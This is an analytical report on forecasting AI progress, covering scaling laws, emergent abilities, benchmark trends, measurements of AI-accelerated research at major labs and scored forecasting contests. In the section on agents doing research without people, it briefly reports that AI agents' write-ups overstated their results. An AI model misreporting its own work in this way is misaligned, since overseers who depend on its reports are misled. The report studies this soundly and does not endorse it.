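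Changes in the trend also take time to detect. Six months after o1-preview came out, Kwa and colleagues could say only that progress might have accelerated. In April 2026, 19 months after the release, Epoch AI published strong evidence of an acceleration, but mainly for programming and mathematics. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow almost fortyfold in 19 months.

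## Whether single abilities appear suddenly

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both combine results from many tasks, and a combined score can rise smoothly even if each ability behind it appears suddenly. If an index gave one point for each of 100 abilities, and AI gained one of them overnight every week or so, the index would rise by about a point a week, and nobody could tell from the graph which ability was coming next. This matters for safety because danger usually comes from particular abilities. People who defend a power grid need to know when AI will be able to break into it, and they can't work that out from a general score.

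### Scaling laws

The smoothest trend in AI is in how well language models predict text. Developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the computing power, C, that developers use for training:

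L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant, and the formula assumes that developers choose the best model size for each amount of computing power. Because the exponent is so small, ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. But some of the measured trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the top.

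Text is never fully predictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the formula. It also treats the law as a local description of the data, because the slope can change from one setup to another.

### OpenAI's prediction errors

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models, which have finished their main training on text but have not been trained further for particular uses. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the figure "log-perplexity", another name for loss, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

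| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Models that differ by only a few percentage points in guessing the next token can therefore have very different abilities. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Yudkowsky and Soares criticized perplexity for this reason, and OpenAI's figures support their criticism. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

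The series also misses a lot of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly moved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Yet the time horizon of OpenAI's models on METR's tasks grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most of that progress came from reasoning and reinforcement learning, and reasoning before answering doesn't lower a base model's loss. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, but a limit based on perplexity alone would not have stopped any of this progress.

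From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell steeply. OpenAI credits this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the average error per token. And a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model scores better on this measure only if its accuracy has risen enough to match its confidence.

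### Emergent abilities and how people score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one arithmetic test, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored far above chance.

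In another test, a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design and about eight times as much training computation. So even GPT-3's developers couldn't tell whether passing the test required a new design or just more training computation.

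Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer needs L correct tokens, the model gets the whole answer right with probability roughly p^L, which can rise sharply while p rises gradually.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic came from how the ability was measured. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jumps into smooth improvement. Using many more test questions showed that even the small models had been scoring slightly above chance. The paper also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which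 gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

### A task with ten steps

The same arithmetic applies to longer tasks. Suppose a single mistake ruins the whole task, and the AI is equally likely to get each step right whatever happened at the others. Its chances of finishing are then:

| Accuracy per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
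| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

Someone who measured single steps would see an AI that started out good and got somewhat better. Someone who measured only the hundred-step task would see nothing at all until the AI was nearly perfect at each step. (Real systems can notice and fix their own mistakes, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

Schaeffer suggested to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models, the reasoning being that if progress is smooth underneath, nothing should come as a surprise. This doesn't follow, because consequences are often all-or-nothing too. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to rob a bank may get no money. If an attack takes a hundred steps, a smooth rise in the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of completing the attack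 from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3.

An attacker may not need a reliable AI either. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, twenty independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. So if the attacker loses little from failed attempts and nobody notices them, the AI becomes dangerous well before it looks competent.

The critique does provide a possible way to get warning. Evaluators who know the steps of a dangerous task can score each one separately and anticipate a rise in success on the whole task. The scores would have to be precise, because an AI that is right 98% of the time at each step completes a hundred-step task 13% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it 37% of the time.

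### Jumps that remain

Gradual scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two large exams using two gradual measures, one of which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. Scores still stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting values of the parameters. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing. As models get larger, the share that succeeds grows gradually, but a graph with one model of each size can show a sudden breakthrough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise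 Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirmed this with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Within a run, the ability appeared abruptly when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to.

These were small models, up to 410 million parameters in the second case. If large models behave similarly, a test on one smaller model is weak evidence about the next larger one, since the smaller model may lack an ability only by chance. Developers can repeat small runs cheaply, but it is hardly practical to train a frontier model ten times to see how often an ability appears.

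Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022, after training small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. One network got nearly all its training examples right within about a thousand steps, but took around a million to get the missing entries right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed the inside of a similar network and found that the mechanism for the general rule had been forming gradually while the test score stayed low. Someone could have seen the improvement coming, but only by knowing what to look for inside the network.

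*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tried to turn such signs into forecasts. The researchers fixed a forecasting rule in advance and applied it to ten new training runs of a kind not used to develop it. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten. The rule also raised no false alarms in 18 runs set up so that the model could not learn the ability. This is encouraging, although with only 18 such runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had to choose the ability beforehand, so this method can't forecast an ability nobody has thought of.

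### Predicting scores from smaller models

For ordinary benchmarks, researchers usually try to predict a large model's score from its loss and the scores of smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in setup also affected the trend. Scores on one common-sense test followed an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another, which used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

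Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, had more success by training a neural network to make the predictions. From the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks for the other 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the model's true future loss. The usual curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

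The average error was only two points, but the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and most of these scores change slowly. Predicting the rest of a training run is also easier than predicting the next generation of models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) attempted the harder problem by using each period's models to predict the next period's. The errors varied a lot between periods. For every method except one based on comparing models in pairs, they were larger when the new models were further ahead of the old ones, which is when people most need forecasts.

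### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Progress on the two earlier tests in the series was a general warning that models would probably come to do well on the third. On Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page, four models from the summer of 2025 scored 41% to 67% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% to 16% on ARC-AGI-2. The best scores are now 99% and 96%.

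The date was much harder to guess. Under the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI uses for its indices, a model whose ability rose at a steady rate from a score of 1% in March to 70% in November would have scored roughly 4% in May, 13% in July and 38% in September. So the rise could have happened without any jump in underlying ability. But a score of 1% in March is compatible with almost any future, because it doesn't show how fast the ability is rising or how much further it has to go. On this imaginary path, people who kept testing would have had perhaps four months of useful warning, starting once the scores had risen clearly above 1%.

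The 30-point gap between the two setups is also a reason to be cautious about low scores. Some of what looks like missing ability may be a poor fit between the model and the test, which someone could fix much faster than they could train a new model.

### Mathematics in 2026

At the end of 2025, AI's record in research mathematics was modest. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found existing solutions online. Another company's system did prove an Erdős problem in six hours, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, thought it was about as hard as a competition question. More promisingly, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem alone, using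 techniques from an unexpected area. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), another mathematician compared AI to a clever graduate student and thought it might reach the level of a postdoctoral researcher within a few years.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. In November Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis. Alpöge chose the general direction and Claude supplied the decisive step. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*,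 and specialists certified the computer-checked proof the day after the announcement. The proof was about 17 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, thezvi reports.

Standard measures showed that AI was getting better at mathematics, but were little help in predicting what it would soon do. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers, the models on Epoch AI's page from the summer of 2025 scored 12% or less, and the best score is now 100%. Time horizons were no better for predicting this. METR estimated the best public model's time horizon at about 16 hours in May, the same month an AI settled a question that had been open for 80 years.

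The early results were better evidence. The unit distance result came six months before the Riemann proof, and after it nobody should have assumed that famous problems were beyond AI's reach. The August result concerned the Riemann hypothesis itself. But partial progress on a famous problem is often followed by decades without further progress, so it would have been hard to predict in August that a full proof was three months away.

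Proofs are an example of all-or-nothing scoring, since a proof with one gap doesn't count. A steady improvement in mathematical reasoning could therefore produce no major theorems for years and then many in a few months. OpenAI's experience suggests that close monitoring doesn't fully solve this problem. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, which is a very direct test, and Pachocki says the groundbreaking results began once it switched to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The lower loss may not have caused them, since the models were improving in many other ways at the same time. OpenAI also published its loss figures only in November, so people outside the company could not have used them as a warning.

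Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, with many fundamental advances in training arriving in quick succession as soon as 2027. Progress in mathematics may not predict this well, because AI research, unlike a proof, depends on experiments. But Pachocki notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. OpenAI also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

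## Measurements of AI-driven research inside the laboratories

Public benchmarks show how quickly released models improve, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI helping with the research. Measuring that requires data from inside the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed some in 2026. Much of it concerns research acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capability improves than it did in a stated earlier period. If research acceleration is 2, one year now brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period.

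### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its assessment on 5 November. In passages that thezvi quotes, METR lists the data it had access to, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on the efficiency of training methods over time, computing power, staff numbers, code changes and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff members, though not about the most sensitive topics.

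The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

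METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI probably caused most of it, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as around 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would be adding only about a quarter of the old rate of progress at the low end of METR's range, and 1.6 times the old rate at the high end. METR also thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share has probably grown since.

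Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. This is relevant to the objection that automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

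Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

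That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for both the 80% figure and the lack of bottlenecks. AI companies give METR access to their models but do not pay it for its work. The comparison of index scores is the easiest part for outsiders to assess.

### What the slopes can and can't show

Comparing the two rates of progress involves plotting each model's index score against its date, drawing one line through the models before October 2025 and another through the later ones, and dividing the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio is 1.9.

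A year is too short to measure a slope well. Suppose the index rises by 10 points a year, one unusually good model adds 9 points at once, and the old rate then resumes. The index gains 19 points that year, the same as if progress had become 1.9 times as fast. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could make a case that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

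The unreleased models are evidence against the idea that Mythos was a one-off. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier published with Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. If Mythos had been a one-off, the models after it should have pulled the estimate down.

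The result also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, so an earlier period that includes many months without reasoning models will have a low average rate. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 5 points in one year, 15 in the next and 19 in the year after that. The last year's gain is 1.9 times the average of the previous two years, but only about 1.3 times the gain of the year just before it. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

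Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks this explains much of the acceleration in the company's public record. For example, the best models from any company might gain 14 points every year, while Anthropic's gain 10 points a year for two years, falling 8 points behind, and then gain 19 in the third. Anthropic's progress would then be 1.9 times as fast as before, even though progress at the frontier hadn't sped up.

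The acceleration looks much smaller for the frontier as a whole. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI reports a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. By these figures, recent progress is about 1.2 times as fast, although the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ.

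But this comparison starts after reasoning models arrived. If progress before them was a half to a third as fast as Epoch AI's 14 points a year, then 16.4 points is 2.3 to 3.5 times the older rate. Similar data can therefore show anything from a slight acceleration to a very large one, depending on the starting date. The later start seems better for judging whether AI's help is speeding up research, because reasoning models were a change of method that researchers made with much less help from AI. Catching up can also explain a company's faster progress only until it reaches the frontier, so if Anthropic stays there and keeps up its recent pace, the frontier as a whole will have to move faster too.

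### Google DeepMind finds no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its October 2026 safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon and found no significant acceleration of its research from start to finish. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company's index of Gemini's progress, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant.

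This doesn't show that nothing changed. The later rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. With only about six months of later data, an increase of that size could easily be real but not statistically significant. The earlier period also runs up to April 2026, so if AI had already begun to speed up Google DeepMind's research in late 2025, the company's baseline would include some of the speed-up.

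The company had other reasons for its conclusion. Its survey of 12 senior managers and specialists found that people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs had gone wrong. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but the share of code changes that researchers handed over completely to an agent had risen only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Argon scored above the earlier trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

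Google's leaders have described the situation differently in public. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. Newer models may explain some of the difference, since almost two months of data had accumulated after the period the report covers. But AI can also do much of the work on a new model without the index rising any faster, if the remaining work is getting harder or people are still the bottleneck. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and it would be useful to update the index with the autumn's models.

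### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI has mostly measured the research process instead of the pace of progress. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

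OpenAI updated these figures in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

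METR's formula can convert the percentages for the two lengths of task into time horizons. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research work rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon rose much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, particularly for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than any of these tasks. But they suggest that the agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

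Naam criticizes benchmarks mainly because the 80% horizon at OpenAI and Google was far shorter than benchmark scores suggested. He attributes this gap partly to researchers choosing clear-cut tasks so that a computer can score them.

The gap is smaller at 50% success. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, about 12 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI. Familiarity with the code made a 5- to 18-fold difference when METR compared contractors with maintainers, so it could explain the whole gap. Naam also grants that exponential growth makes up for large gaps quickly. Even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each. His more important claim is that performance on real work is improving more slowly than benchmark scores, which would mean the gap will keep growing. OpenAI's figures support this claim at 80% success and, less strongly,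 at 50%.

OpenAI points out that the choice of tasks could distort its numbers too. Suppose researchers first give agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks, which they complete 79% of the time, and coding tasks for running models, which they complete 25% of the time. The overall success rate will be 52%. If the researchers notice which tasks go well and shift to 80% monitoring tasks, the overall rate rises to 68% even though the agents haven't improved. The numbers could also understate improvement, because people tend to hand over harder problems as they come to trust a tool. OpenAI uses another AI system to judge whether the agents succeeded, which adds another source of error. In its September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention by a person.

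Agents so far contribute much less to choosing what to study. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of their output in OpenAI's September data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers in charge of the main training for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all their main ideas to people.

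This is a small change over two months, and the evidence for it relies on researchers' memories of who thought of what. It still matters because coming up with ideas is the part of the job where people have kept the clearest advantage. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that it would last long.

### Research without people in charge

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could come up with a new training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). As a benchmark, the researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave agents that had never seen the technique thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and asked them to find an improvement of their own. The best agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.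 The agents' write-ups also overstated the results.

Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. Both already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether they could have invented it.

This is good evidence that the agents could not replace the researchers who invented this method, but weaker evidence about how they compare with ordinary researchers. Epoch AI used a method that worked well enough to publish, and presumably most human attempts at a new training method don't produce one that good. If a hundred capable people had spent the same amount on the same problem, the typical result might have been nearer to 15% than to 100%. The test also covered only one technique, which is a small sample.

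R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a broader test by researchers from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on AI use. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

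The agents had no trouble reading the literature, setting up the computers or running hundreds of experiments. They were bad at deciding which ideas deserved more time and at giving up on those that weren't working. Both spent less than half of their budgets, and one declared the project finished seven hours early, shortly after its reviewer had criticised the paper. The human reviewers may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own, but they also complained that the writing was nearly impossible to follow. Many of the faults they found had already appeared in the agents' own automated reviews.

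Neither test contradicts METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR estimated how fast a company progresses when its researchers use AI, whereas the agents in these tests worked without researchers. An AI that is good at running experiments but bad at choosing them could still be very helpful to a researcher who chooses well. The agents in both tests were also weaker than the models Anthropic was using internally by the autumn. The tests do make it less likely that the agents of mid-2026 could have kept AI research going at anything like its present pace without human researchers.

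### How productive researchers think they are

Anthropic's staff gave estimates of AI's help that were much higher than those from any of the index comparisons. Users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence.

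People can be bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 trial, METR (2026) randomly chose which tasks experienced software developers did with AI and which they did without it. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

AI has improved greatly since then, and METR believes developers were probably working faster with it by early 2026. But its attempt to repeat the trial was hard to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. The early trial is therefore weak evidence of how useful today's AI is, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's own estimates. METR (2026) put little weight on an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic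 risk report, partly for the same reason and partly because of the small samples and the wording of the questions.

Even an honest and accurate answer about productivity might overstate how much the research has gained. A researcher who has AI produce ten extra analyses in an afternoon might report being ten times as productive, but the research has gained much less than that if nobody would have bothered with nine of those analyses before.

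Counting code doesn't rely on opinion, but it is an imperfect measure of output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If AI takes two lines to do what a person would have done in one, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

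A large gain for each researcher can also be consistent with a much smaller one for the company, because research needs computing power as well as labour. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, as in one of the growth models, 12 times as much labour makes progress only about 2.3 times as fast. The staff's estimate could therefore be consistent with METR's, but the weight is so uncertain that this does little to confirm either.

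### Why the measurements disagree

The three comparisons of index scores differ in whose models they include and in what they count as the past:

| Index | Earlier period | Later period | Later rate compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, including unreleased models | before October 2025 | since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's version, compared with Epoch AI's | since late 2024 | since August 2025 | 1.2 times |
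| Google DeepMind's | before April 2026 | since April 2026 | 1.3 times, not significant |

Some of the disagreement could be real, since Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google DeepMind or have more research suited to AI. But the differences in method are large enough to produce numbers like these even if AI were helping all three companies equally. This would be easy to check if each company published its scores, including those of unreleased models, for the same set of tests and the same two periods. Naam has called on Anthropic in particular to release data as detailed as OpenAI's.

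All the indices also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so an index could show a doubling while the work that matters most for building the next model speeds up by less. METR restricted its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

The causes of the acceleration are even harder to determine than its size. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Naam, but left open how much of it came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but that is only one of those inputs. The two sides may also be classifying the same thing differently. When a company spends more on running AI agents, an economist can record it as extra spending, while METR would count the resulting progress as AI's contribution. The amounts are no longer small,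 since at list prices the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September.

Whatever the cause, progress could be twice as fast without still accelerating. AI might have doubled the speed of research just once, which would fit Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback loop could not yet sustain itself. The index scores are still too imprecise to tell. After a year of data, the confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise in research acceleration from 2 to 2.5 would not be detectable from the slope alone.

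## Forecasts checked against events

Several groups have published numerical forecasts of AI progress and later scored them. Their results help show whether forecasters who extended existing trends did better than those who expected breaks or delays.

### Predicting MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, started a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be each June through 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

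The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and to 52% by 2025. The score reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely, and Steinhardt believed most AI researchers would have been even further off. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured how well image-recognition systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, and Steinhardt worried that safety was falling behind.

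The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. There was also almost no trend to extend in 2021, because researchers had tried so few models on the benchmark. So the first year is good evidence that scores on a single benchmark can jump, but it is only weak evidence about how well extrapolation works.

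In July 2022, just after Minerva, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the new scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but still put MMLU far too low. Steinhardt warned that two questions were a weak test, and he found mistakes in his own reasoning, such as forgetting that larger models would also train on more data.

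### Later contests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about technology and global risks. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score AI reached on the MATH benchmark and 7.2% to its score on MMLU, while experts had given 21.4% and 25%. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about every technology, since they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

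The institute also tested two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the recent trend continues. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no good evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. This supports extrapolation less than it seems to, because many questions were about things that change slowly, such as energy costs.

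A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 is a more direct test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
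| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate, and Epoch AI thinks one reason is that some people reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending its trend. The revenue forecast was too low, partly because it started from an outdated figure. Even from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion, the yearly doubling or tripling that many respondents assumed would have left their forecasts well below actual revenue.

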